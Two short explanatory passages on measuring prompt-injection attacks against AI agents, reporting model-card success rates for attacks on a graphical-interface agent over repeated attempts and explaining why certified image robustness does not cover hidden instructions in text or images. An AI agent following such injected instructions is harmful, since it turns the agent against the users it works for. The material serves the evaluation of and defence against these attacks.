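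Anthropic's cards also report measured rates. According to VentureBeat, the card for the older Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. If every attempt on the graphical agent had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly all attackers would have succeeded within about 20 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. A single average rate therefore can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The card for the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes prompt injection evaluations, according to its summary.

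A certificate holds within its radius no matter how many altered images an attacker tries, apart from the sampling error in each vote. But it could not replace these tests, because hidden instructions usually arrive as text or as writing in an image, and both lie far outside the L2 radii that anyone has certified. This may be one reason developers measure attacks instead. OpenAI similarly cautioned that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.
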